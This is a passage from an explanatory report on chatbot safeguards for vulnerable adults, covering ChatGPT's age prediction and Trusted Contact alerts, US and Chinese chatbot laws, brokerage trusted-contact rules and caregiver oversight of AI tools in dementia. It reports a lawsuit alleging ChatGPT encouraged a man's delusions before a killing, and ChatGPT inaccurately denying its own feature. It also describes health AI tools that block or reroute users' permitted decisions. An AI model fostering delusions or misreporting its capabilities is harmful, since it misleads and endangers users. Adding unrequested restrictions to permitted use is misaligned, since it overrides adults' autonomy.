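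Finally, parental controls end on a known date. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so a teenager with an overly strict parent spends at most five years under the controls, and many get more freedom along the way. For an adult with dementia, controls are likely to tighten over time. For someone with an intellectual disability, settings that seemed sensible at 18 could still be in place at 60 because nobody thought to remove them.

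An expiry date is the obvious substitute for the birthday that ends parental controls. A link could lapse after six months unless the adult renews it or, if the adult can't make that decision, someone with legal authority gives fresh reasons for it. This would be a nuisance for families dealing with dementia, who would have to keep renewing a link as it became more necessary. A longer interval for them might be a reasonable compromise.

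### Adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers

Some adults are already getting teenage protections by mistake. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter content rules for users aged 13 to 17, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that, as well as using the date of birth that users give, the company estimates age from signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The system can move someone from the adult version to the teenage one. When OpenAI was planning the system, it said it would default to the under-18 version if a user's age was uncertain.

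TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports on adults stuck in teen mode, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says that a similar system at YouTube wrongly flagged countless adults. It is unclear how often this happens on ChatGPT, or whether it happens more to vulnerable adults. It plausibly could, since a woman with an intellectual disability who asks for help with simple reading and likes to discuss cartoons may look like a 13-year-old to such a system.

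To get out, she would have to verify her age with Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called its age checks a worthwhile privacy compromise for adults. The check is a minor annoyance for most adults, but it may be a real obstacle for someone who has no passport or driving licence, or who can't follow the steps alone.

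The mistake doesn't give her parents control, because she would still have to accept an invitation from them. It restricts romantic roleplay, among other things, and presumably stops her from naming a Trusted Contact, since that feature is for adults. Some families might welcome the stricter rules, but she would get them because software misjudged her age, without anybody asking whether she needed or wanted them. Adults who want a stricter filter can turn on "Reduce sensitive content", though it applies only some of the teenage protections.

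### Turning 18 with a disability or a serious mental illness

The opposite problem arises when a teenager who does need help becomes an adult. OpenAI notifies the user and any linked parent about a week before the teenage protections end, according to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Once they end, the parent can no longer manage the settings, and quiet hours and safety alerts stop.

Ending parental controls at 18 is right for most people. But suppose a young woman with an intellectual disability talks to ChatGPT all night unless her mother blocks it after ten o'clock. Her judgment and her need for sleep don't change when she turns 18. OpenAI lists no exception for disability, or for a parent whom a court has appointed as guardian. If its system wrongly decides at 17 that she is already an adult, she has to verify her age herself. Her mother can't do it for her, even if the steps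 are too hard for her to manage alone.

Parental controls end at 18, which is an especially bad time for serious mental illness because psychosis often begins between the late teens and the mid-twenties. A father who would have received an alert about self-harm when his son was 17 gets none at 18 unless the son names him as a Trusted Contact.

OpenAI says that a parent may be able to send a new invitation after the change, which the adult would have to accept. It is unclear how much of the parental controls this would restore, because OpenAI also describes them as being for teenagers, and Engadget reports that they are available only to users under 18. If it works, it might suit the young woman quite well, because she would have to agree to it and could leave whenever she liked, although her mother would find out if she left.

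A week is very little notice for someone who may need the choice explained several times. OpenAI could raise the subject months earlier and ask in plain language whether she wants her mother to keep getting alerts and managing her quiet hours. If she understands the question and says no, her mother should normally have to accept that.

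## How does an alert to a trusted contact work?

OpenAI released Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. An adult who uses ChatGPT can name one other adult, and OpenAI may send that person an alert, without any chat content, if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide.

### From the invitation to the alert

In ChatGPT's settings, the user enters the contact's name, email address and, preferably, phone number. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, but doesn't need a ChatGPT account. ChatGPT then sends an invitation, and the feature becomes active only if the contact accepts within a week. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, a user can't invite the same person again after that person has declined. A brother might mistake the invitation for a scam and decline it, so it is worth talking to him first, as OpenAI advises.

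From then on, automated systems look for talk of suicide that may indicate a serious concern. When they flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests opening lines for getting in touch with that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour.

The user always gets this warning first. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if no warning appears, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact won't be notified. The warning is fair to the user and may itself do some good, because someone who knows his sister is about to get a worrying text may decide to call her first. But it also warns a user who is determined not to be stopped. He can remove his sister as his trusted contact in settings, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that would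 stop an alert already under review. He also learns roughly which messages trigger the system and can write more carefully next time.

The alert is a few lines long. OpenAI's sample names the user, states that they discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", and asks the contact to reach out. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes a vaguer first message, in which the user "may be going through a difficult time" and the contact sees the mention of suicide only after opening the details. The more direct version seems better as a first message, since a busy person might not act on the vague one for days.

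OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the recipient to check in calmly, listen and, if worried, ask directly about suicide, because research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. It warns against making the person feel guilty, such as by telling them how much their death would hurt everyone. This warning seems especially sensible for someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who already worried about how her death would affect her family.

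If the contact can't reach the user, OpenAI suggests trying another way, asking another trusted person to check, and calling emergency services if the danger may be immediate. So a user who agreed to have one person told may be visited by a neighbour or a police officer. OpenAI tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe, but many will still feel responsible.

The user can remove the contact in settings, and the contact gets a short notice of the removal. A contact who has already accepted has to write to OpenAI's support staff to withdraw, and the removal may take up to a week. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, even correcting the contact's phone number means removing them and sending a new invitation. A removal notice might therefore mean that the user is updating a number, or that they are planning something and don't want to be interrupted.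 The notice doesn't show which, so the contact should probably ask.

### What the alerts don't cover

At launch, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its help pages now refer to suicide. It is unclear whether the policy changed or only the wording. If the policy changed, talk of cutting oneself without wanting to die may no longer trigger an alert.

Delusions, mania, scams and dependence on the chatbot don't trigger an alert, although OpenAI has worked on how ChatGPT responds to psychosis, mania and emotional reliance as well as to suicide. If the father with early dementia named his daughter as his contact, she would get no alert about his fear of the neighbours or a plan to wire his savings to a stranger.

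There are reasons to be slower with alerts about delusions. A reviewer with under an hour can't check whether a user's neighbours really are thieves, and the warning to the user could do harm. A man who already suspects his sister of plotting against him may take the news that OpenAI is about to contact her as proof. But OpenAI already looks for risk that builds up across conversations, and psychiatrists and psychologists advise it on how much earlier context matters. Mania might be a good condition to start with, since some people with bipolar disorder could decide beforehand what a relative should be told.

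As of September 2026, Trusted Contact didn't work in ChatGPT Voice either, according to NPR. OpenAI said it was working on this, and doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026) reports that 150 million people use ChatGPT Voice each week, about a sixth of the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had in February. Many of them presumably type as well, but people with poor sight, shaky hands or limited reading depend more on speech, so the gap probably matters most for older and intellectually disabled users. Someone who has set up a contact might also assume that it protects them when they talk.

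The feature works only on personal accounts, so a student can't use it on a ChatGPT Edu account provided by their university. Each account has one contact, so OpenAI has no one else to try if that person's phone is off overnight. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone.

### What other chatbots do instead

No other well-known chatbot seems to have an equivalent for adults. Most direct users to a helpline and leave the next step to them.

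Anthropic shows a banner with crisis services when its systems detect possible suicidal thoughts in a conversation with Claude, its chatbot. The detection deliberately includes fiction with strong themes of suicide and users who want advice on helping someone else. That breadth is reasonable for a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but it would be a bad basis for alerts because the novelist's mother couldn't ignore a text about suicide. Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns from third parties, so a worried relative could report one, but the company doesn't describe what it would do next.

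Google's approach is to make the helpline easier to reach. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Gemini that lets a user in crisis call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch. The option to get professional help stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google's charitable arm is also giving hotlines $30 million over three years, which seems wise because so many chatbots send people to them.

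The smaller companies offer less. Replika tells users in crisis to leave the app and call emergency services. Character.AI introduced a keyword-triggered pop-up with a suicide prevention helpline, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Inflection AI's chatbot Pi refers users to local crisis services under the company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), and the companion app CHAI does much the same, according to its *Urgent Help and Support Services*.

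Meta is the exception, because the system it is building to contact emergency services would also cover adults. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company already contacts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and did so over 19,000 times worldwide in the previous year. The new system would extend this practice. Meta doesn't mention users needing to enrol, so the system could help people who would never name a contact. It could also send police to the home of someone who never agreed to it and would have preferred a call from a friend.

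### How many of the alerts would be right?

OpenAI hasn't published how often its alerts are wrong, but a hypothetical example shows what that rate depends on. Suppose a million users have enrolled and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show real signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The 0.15% figure is OpenAI's estimate for all users in 2025, and every other figure in the example is an assumption.

| Stage | Users with real signs | Everyone else |
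|---|---|---|
| Enrolled users | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| Software flags 90% of real cases and 0.5% of the rest | 1,350 | about 4,990 |
| Reviewers keep 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones | about 1,215 | about 250 |

False flags outnumber true ones by nearly four to one because the software's 0.5% error rate applies to almost a million people. After the reviewers dismiss most of the false flags, about 83% of the remaining 1,465 alerts concern someone with real signs of risk. No alert goes out for the other 285 people with real signs, because the software misses 150 and the reviewers wrongly dismiss 135.

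The result depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they let through 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, OpenAI would send about 1,000 false alerts a week, and 45% of all alerts would be false.

Even with good reviewers, many more people would get a false warning than a false alert. ChatGPT warns the user whenever it sends a conversation for review, so each week it would tell about 4,990 people who weren't at risk that OpenAI might alert their trusted contact. That is about 260,000 false warnings a year, or one for every four enrolled users. Many would probably go to the same people, such as nurses, crime writers and people with a dark sense of humour.

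The example works out to about 38 flags an hour for every million users with a trusted contact. If 2% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one, reviewers would face about 680 flags an hour, day and night, which is far too many for a small team. So either few people have enrolled, or OpenAI's software flags far fewer conversations than the example assumes. If the software flags fewer, it may also miss more of the people at risk.

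### What the mistakes cost

A false alert frightens the contact and may badly embarrass the user. Meta, which alerts parents when in doubt, acknowledges that the alerts can be distressing. OpenAI has more reason to be careful with adults. For example, a 40-year-old woman may have spent years persuading her mother to stop worrying about her, and one text could undo that.

A false alert is also hard to clear up, because the contact can't see what the user wrote. If a man tells his sister that he was only writing a short story, she can't know whether that is true or whether he is hiding a plan to kill himself, unless he shows her the chat. This is a real drawback of leaving out the content, but it is probably worth accepting, because many people would never enrol if an alert came with a transcript.

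A missed alert can lead to a death that the contact could have prevented. In the example, 19% of enrolled users with real signs of risk trigger no alert, and that figure excludes anything users say in voice chats or to other chatbots.

OpenAI could miss fewer people by skipping the human review and alerting the contact after every flag. In the example, this would send 135 more true alerts and 4,740 more false ones, or about 35 false alerts for each extra true one. If one true alert in a hundred prevents a death, which is only a guess, skipping the review would prevent one more death for every 3,500 extra false alerts.

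The review seems worth keeping as long as it takes less than an hour. Skipping it would make alerts faster but cause more false alarms. Some people would accept that trade, and it would be hard to argue against if users kept their contacts anyway. But a user whose mother has received two false alarms is likely to remove her as a contact, and then no alert can go out when the danger is real.

### Will the people at highest risk sign up?

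The example so far assumes that everyone has enrolled. Suppose instead that only 2% of a million ChatGPT users have. Of the 1,500 people with real signs of risk, 30 would have a contact, and OpenAI would send an alert for about 24 of them. Perfect software and reviewers would raise that number only to 30, while doubling enrolment to 4% would raise it to about 49. If enrolment is close to this low, OpenAI would help many more people by increasing it than by improving detection.

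ChatGPT doesn't seem to do much to tell users about Trusted Contact. In September 2026, NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee looked into this and found that ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to her, to an editor or to several other users they checked with. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT, Megan Lim, then opened an account. The app asked her to pick a voice but not a trusted contact. When she asked about Trusted Contact by name, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It didn't confirm that it had the feature until Chatterjee insisted.

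The test was small, and Lim seems to have been using ChatGPT Voice, where the feature doesn't work, which might explain the denial. It was still a bad answer, especially as OpenAI tells users on its help page to ask ChatGPT about their trusted contact. OpenAI reports "good adoption" but gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can say whether 2% is too high or too low.

OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal. That is better than nothing, but it comes late, because the contact has up to a week to accept and OpenAI can't alert them until they do. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

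The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Her non-profit, Now Matters Now, runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived a suicide attempt. In focus groups earlier in 2026, these people said it would help to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, makes a similar argument in OpenAI's launch announcement. His association worked with OpenAI on the feature, so the focus groups are more independent support for the idea.

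However, Whiteside says the people in her groups wanted somebody they could contact when they felt overwhelmed, which isn't quite the same as wanting a company to alert that person. ChatGPT's suggestion to contact a friend, with some opening lines, might give them most of what they asked for. They had already joined a support group, so they were used to telling other people about their suicidal thoughts.

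Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, worries about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She told NPR that they may be more reluctant to respond when a chatbot suggests naming a contact, because people seriously considering suicide tend to see themselves as a burden. She thinks ChatGPT can't replace a trained professional who helps a patient decide whom to name, but she sees the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

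OpenAI's suggested wording for inviting a contact may make this reluctance worse. One sample message begins with the sender admitting that they sometimes have a really hard time and find it difficult to ask for help. For someone who turned to ChatGPT to avoid worrying their family, as many people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey did, this is close to the conversation they have been avoiding. People who do have that conversation may benefit more from it than from any later alert, because someone now knows to ask how they are.

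Before the launch, Futurism pointed out that people with no history of serious mental illness may see no reason to sign up. Sophie Rottenberg had no such history, and she probably wouldn't have looked for this feature in the settings while she was well.

OpenAI could avoid much of this by asking every adult to name a contact when they open an account, just as a doctor's surgery asks for an emergency contact, and making it easy to decline. People would name someone while they were well, without having to admit to being in trouble. Some would choose carelessly, and some would name a partner they later came to fear, so ChatGPT should ask every year or so whether the choice is still right.

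Even then, many people would decline. If OpenAI detects a crisis and the user has named nobody, ChatGPT can only respond supportively, according to NPR, for instance by urging the user to contact someone they love or to call the 988 crisis line.

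## What must companies do when an adult is at risk?

OpenAI offers Trusted Contact voluntarily, and users choose whether to turn it on. American state laws on chatbots require less than this, and China's rules require much more. The rule for American brokerage firms falls between the two. Regulators wrote it to protect people's savings, but it may suit chatbots better than the state laws or China's rules.

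### American states require a referral

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Hawaii's is also in force. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

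According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocols to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend them to eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users with severe or recurring crises. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis resources, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice.

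None of the twelve laws appears to require a company to tell an adult's relatives anything, or to let adults name a trusted contact. Most give minors extra protection, generally including parental controls, but adults get no equivalent. It is less clear whether any pending bill would give them one. Austin Gordon's mother is asking a court to make OpenAI notify emergency contacts, which suggests that no statute already requires it.

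These laws would probably have changed little for Sophie Rottenberg, because ChatGPT gave her the number of a crisis line even though she had told it not to. They might have done more for Gordon, whom ChatGPT pointed to a hotline only once. But in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, suggesting a friend or relative was more closely linked to users seeking help than suggesting a hotline, which is what the laws require. Oregon's "additional intervention" could be a good place to try suggesting a friend or relative, since it is for people who have seen the hotline and are still talking about suicide.

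Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that California relies largely on transparency and on users' right to sue for damages. This leaves companies free to choose their own safeguards. A company that fears lawsuits might go beyond the minimum and offer a trusted-contact feature. Or its lawyers might decide that mishandling a call to a family member is a bigger legal risk than only showing the user a helpline number.

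### China requires a contact for every user

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies adopted the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction (Article 2). Their crisis rules differ greatly from those in the government's December 2025 draft.

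| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and elderly users, when they register (Article 11) | All users (Article 12) |
| When the company must tell that person | When any user explicitly raises carrying out suicide or self-harm (Article 11), or an elderly user's life, health or property is in danger (Article 13) | When any user clearly shows a life-threatening crisis such as suicide or self-harm, or is facing or has suffered a major financial loss (Article 13) |
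| Human takeover of the conversation | Compulsory when a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm (Article 11) | No such duty |
| Chatbots that imitate relatives | Not allowed for elderly users (Article 13) | Not allowed for minors (Article 14) |
| Fines in the Measures themselves | None (Article 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 (Article 30) |

The final text extends the draft's request for an emergency contact from elderly users to all users. The only remaining provision specific to elderly users is Article 15, which requires companies to guide them in healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help.

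The rule on financial loss would help the father with early dementia. If he told a companion chatbot in China that he was about to wire his savings to a stranger, and the company noticed, it would have to tell his daughter, provided she was his contact. Trusted Contact would not alert her. But the same rule would apply to a healthy 45-year-old who had lost his savings on shares and was confiding in a chatbot because he couldn't face telling his wife. He may have named her as his contact only because the registration form asked for one. Article 12 gives him no right to refuse to name a contact, though he could presumably name a friend instead or give a wrong number.

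Article 13 doesn't specify what a company should tell the contact. Article 16 stops companies from giving users' conversations to third parties without clear consent, unless the law provides otherwise. This suggests that the alert shouldn't include a transcript, but a company could argue that Article 13 does provide otherwise. One company might therefore just ask the wife to call her husband, while another might give her an account of his losses.

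Article 13 also does not require a person to check the case first. Without human reviewers, most alerts in the earlier example would have been false. The Chinese duty applies only when the danger is clear, which should reduce false alerts, but companies that fear punishment for missing a case have a reason to send alerts even when the danger is unclear.

The human takeover in the draft would have put a person into the conversation. According to Singer and Sheehan, Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected that someone else suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. This seems right, especially for someone who is already paranoid. His objection is more to the surprise than to human help, so a chatbot could avoid much of the problem by asking first. People's answers would vary a lot, since respondents in Varadarajan and colleagues'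 survey were divided over being connected to a human immediately.

The takeover would also have been very hard to staff. The government dropped it, but it isn't clear whether this was because of the cost, Daum's objection or something else. The final text is probably an improvement here, because a user who accepts that a human will read an alert about them might still find it unbearable to have a stranger typing in the chat.

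### How Chinese companies responded

Large companies reduced their exposure to the rules by closing features. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-built personas around 15 July, with about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used personas. Some users had modelled personas on a dead partner or relative and wrote online about losing that person again. Doubao's maker, ByteDance, directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps carried on.

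A grieving widow who loses her chatbot persona this way does not gain an emergency contact. She may move to a smaller app with weaker safeguards or confide in the general assistant that Doubao left running. The Measures exclude work assistants and question-answering tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, and it is unclear when an ordinary assistant meets that condition. Most of the twelve American laws are similarly limited, covering only chatbots with human-like features that keep up a relationship, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The broader definition seems better for people like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in a general assistant.

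The fines alone are unlikely to worry a company of ByteDance's size, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (2026), a paper on the Chinese draft, Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan contrasts the two countries' approaches. In Xin's account, New York and California leave the relationship with a chatbot to the user's rational choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and embedded in relationships with other people. Neither approach depends on whether a particular adult can make a particular decision, so the American one leaves a man with advanced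 dementia to his own choices, while under the Chinese one a company may call a man's wife even when he is able to decide for himself.

Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single standard and propose adding users' mental condition. This would cover a 30-year-old with schizophrenia, whom the rules for minors and elderly people miss. But the company would need to know or guess his diagnosis, and many people would rather give it a phone number than a psychiatric history. Asking every user for a contact at least avoids the need for a diagnosis. In an interview with Legal Affairs Reference (2026) after the Measures took effect, Xin said regulators still have to work out in practice how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

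### Brokerage firms have to ask, and customers can decline

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms. Since February 2018, its Rule 4512 has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when someone opens a personal account. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-31*, published in 2022, asking the customer for a name normally meets this requirement, and the firm can open the account even if the customer declines.

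The firm must first tell the customer in writing what it may discuss with the contact. It may share account information to address possible financial exploitation, check the customer's current contact details and health, or ask whether there is a guardian, executor, trustee or holder of a power of attorney. The contact gets no authority over the account, so a daughter who learned that her father had tried to send $40,000 to a stranger couldn't cancel the transfer.

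Under a related rule, 2165, a firm that reasonably believes someone is exploiting certain customers can temporarily hold a payment or transaction. It then has two business days to notify the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, but it doesn't have to notify a contact it reasonably suspects of the exploitation. Chatbot companies should copy this exception, because a user may confide that the partner she once named as her contact is threatening her.

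Brokerage firms also don't have to tell people that a customer has named them as a contact, whereas OpenAI's contacts have to accept an invitation. The brokerage approach spares the customer an awkward conversation and doesn't depend on the contact answering an email. But a brother who first learns of his role when a stranger calls about his sister's health may well hang up. OpenAI's approach seems better for suicide alerts, because the contact can refuse a frightening job or talk to the user before anything goes wrong.

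Fewer than half of investors have a trusted contact. A December 2022 survey found that 38% had authorised one, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023), and a FINRA executive called this too low. The Akron Legal News reports 42% from the FINRA Foundation's 2024 survey. FINRA encourages firms to make customers either name someone or expressly decline, and to ask again during account reviews.

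If even 42% of users enrolled in Trusted Contact, instead of the 2% imagined earlier, OpenAI would send alerts for about 510 of the 1,500 people with real signs of suicidal planning, up from 24, given a million users and the same error rates. This assumes that people at risk enrol as often as everyone else, which is doubtful. Naming someone for a chatbot to contact about suicide is also harder than naming someone for a broker to call about fraud.

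The best evidence of benefit comes from related state laws that let financial professionals contact a customer's trusted contact and halt suspicious payments. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compared counties with and without these laws, which states adopted at different times. A later version of the study found that elder financial abuse fell by 0.3 cases a month per county by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth. The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated.

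These falls were 7% and 15% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of cases normally varies. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* describes the second figure as a 15% cut in abuse, which is a different claim. Part of the evidence was a drop in reports to the US Treasury, and reports could fall simply because advisers settle problems without reporting them. But financial crimes against older people also fell in FBI data, so less reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers found no increase in complaints or regulatory action against advisers.

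The study can't separate the effect of the phone call from the effect of the payment hold. This matters a lot for chatbots, because a firm can freeze a transfer while it tries to reach the daughter, but OpenAI has no similar way to pause a suicidal crisis. The result is therefore better evidence for alerts about scams than about suicide. It would apply most directly to a chatbot that makes payments and could hold a large one until somebody had spoken to the user.

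Lawmakers could still borrow the basic arrangement by requiring chatbot companies to ask every adult for a trusted contact, accept a refusal, and explain beforehand what they would tell the contact and when. The rule would be hard to apply to people who use a chatbot without an account, but it would cost companies little, and no competent adult would have to name anyone.

### Telling a relative or telling the police

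A company can also send a worrying message to the police, which the user may not expect. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why this feels so different from a call to the user's sister. The theory holds that sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person disclosed it. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it is shared. If any of these changes, the sharing needs a new justification.

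Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she can't go on. If the company alerts her sister, the information reaches someone new, but the woman chose her sister as a contact and agreed to when the company could alert her. If the company sends the message to the police, the woman may not have agreed to the recipient or the circumstances. The purpose can also change, since the police may use it to prosecute someone.

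Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, apply this theory to companies that contact the authorities without a request. They consider a referral justified only if life or physical safety is in serious danger, a human decides based on facts in the conversation, the company shares no more than necessary, and it has published its criteria and procedures in advance. Normally the danger should also be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for someone who is visibly preparing an attack but has not named a date or victim. They recommend sending cases of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police, and telling the user about a referral once the danger has passed.

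The researchers set aside alerts to relatives because these mainly lead to care rather than investigation, but their test is useful for such alerts too. Trusted Contact does fairly well on it because people review each case, the alert leaves out the conversation, and the user agrees in advance and gets a warning. The brokerage rule also does well on advance notice. China's Measures do worse because they don't require a human decision or specify how much the contact may learn.

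In October 2026, the researchers collected public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and judged 27 of them against these criteria. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent danger to other people and stated that humans make the decision. This holds only if its safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy, which allows sharing with governments for broader reasons, including protecting property. OpenAI was also the only company to rule out sending self-harm cases to the police, in a notice from August 2025. None of the six companies disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or promised to tell the user afterwards.

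The study covers what companies publish, so their actual practice could be better or worse. Still, a user can look up what Trusted Contact would tell a relative, but with most companies she can't find out whether the same messages might lead to a police visit.

Cheon and colleagues describe two cases that show why companies find referrals to the police difficult. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so it can refer a case even if the user hasn't stated a target, means or timing. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman for written threats after Anthropic reported that she had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. She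 says she was using Claude as a diary.

For cases that fall short of their criteria, Cheon and colleagues suggest warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling. Alerting a trusted contact could be a useful step between these measures and calling the police. A brother may know things that a reviewer at Anthropic can't, such as whether his sister owns a gun, has stopped taking her medication or has been writing violent stories since she was 15. He can also visit her without the risk of arrest that comes with a police visit.

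But a relative may be the person in danger. Singer and Sheehan mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. A mother in that position needs a warning more than anyone, yet telling her son that the company is about to contact her could make him more dangerous. OpenAI's rule of always warning the user first makes sense when the user is at risk of suicide, but it would be reckless when the user might harm the relative being contacted.

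## What happens when caregivers supervise AI use in dementia?

Suicide alerts cover very little of what worries a family living with dementia. The daughter in the earlier example is more likely to wonder whether her father followed a chatbot's advice about his medication, or whether he should still be changing the chatbot's settings himself. Some AI tools for older people already give relatives and doctors a say in these matters, and researchers have asked users what they think of this.

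### What users and their doctors want

Yibo Meng, Jingruo Chen and colleagues presented *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* at an accessibility conference in October 2026. They studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment (mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11). They interviewed 31 of them directly. For each of the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a caregiver. The researchers report that these caregivers were seven doctors and seven relatives, but their participant list has six doctors and eight relatives.

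Most participants used AI tools made for health, such as assistants that answer medical questions, apps for managing a condition, and memory exercises. Only 12 used a chatbot for companionship. The researchers found five ways these tools limited or guided their users.

| Mechanism | What the tools did | A user's objection | A doctor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Gave several possibilities instead of a diagnosis, or suggested seeing a doctor | Sometimes he only wants a general idea | Wrong information can easily enter patients' minds |
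| Human oversight embedding | Brought in a relative or clinician before the user could act | He can decide some things himself | Doctors are accountable, which makes people feel secure |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asked questions to help the user remember or reason, instead of answering at once | He is tired and wants to chat normally | People need to keep using their brains |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Cut long conversations short or suggested doing something else | The chatbot is more convenient than other people | AI could weaken relationships that are already fragile |
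| Risk transparency and control | Gave notice of recording and risks, and let relatives adjust permissions | He didn't understand the notice, and it made him uneasy | Vulnerable patients need help protecting their privacy |

All the reasons in the last column come from doctors, though a patient reported one of them. A doctor may feel responsible for a patient's safety but doesn't have to be in the house when the app requires a second person's face. The quoted relatives mostly describe what happens at home and don't defend the restrictions, so the published interviews are better evidence that patients disagree with doctors than that they disagree with their families.

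The face scan mentioned earlier stopped a 60-year-old man with mild impairment from changing the time of a reminder. In another case, an app advised a 70-year-old man to show his daughter its answer rather than decide alone. He handed her the phone, and she told him what to do. Some health apps also sent abnormal readings straight to caregivers.

These are quite different kinds of oversight. The first man could not avoid the face scan, while the second could presumably have ignored the advice. A person whose readings go straight to a caregiver might not even notice.

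The face scan makes some sense if the reminder was for medicine, since moving a dose by several hours can matter. But the app could have made the change and told the family, who could have called him if the new time was a problem. He would still have made the decision himself, and a mistake would have been easy to reverse. Requiring approval beforehand makes more sense for something harder to undo, such as sending a large payment.

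A 67-year-old man in the study resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. He didn't object to every safeguard, and he trusted the system more when it declined to diagnose his dizziness. A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she could once complete alone now took many steps and involved other people.

Oversight can also make people less open. A 65-year-old man said that because the system told him it was recording, "I don't dare to say everything." Telling him is fair, but he may now keep quiet about a symptom his doctor would want to know about.

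### When nobody complains

Almost everyone with mild impairment had conflicts of this kind, as did many people with moderate impairment. Such conflicts were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment, but these people may still have minded the restrictions.

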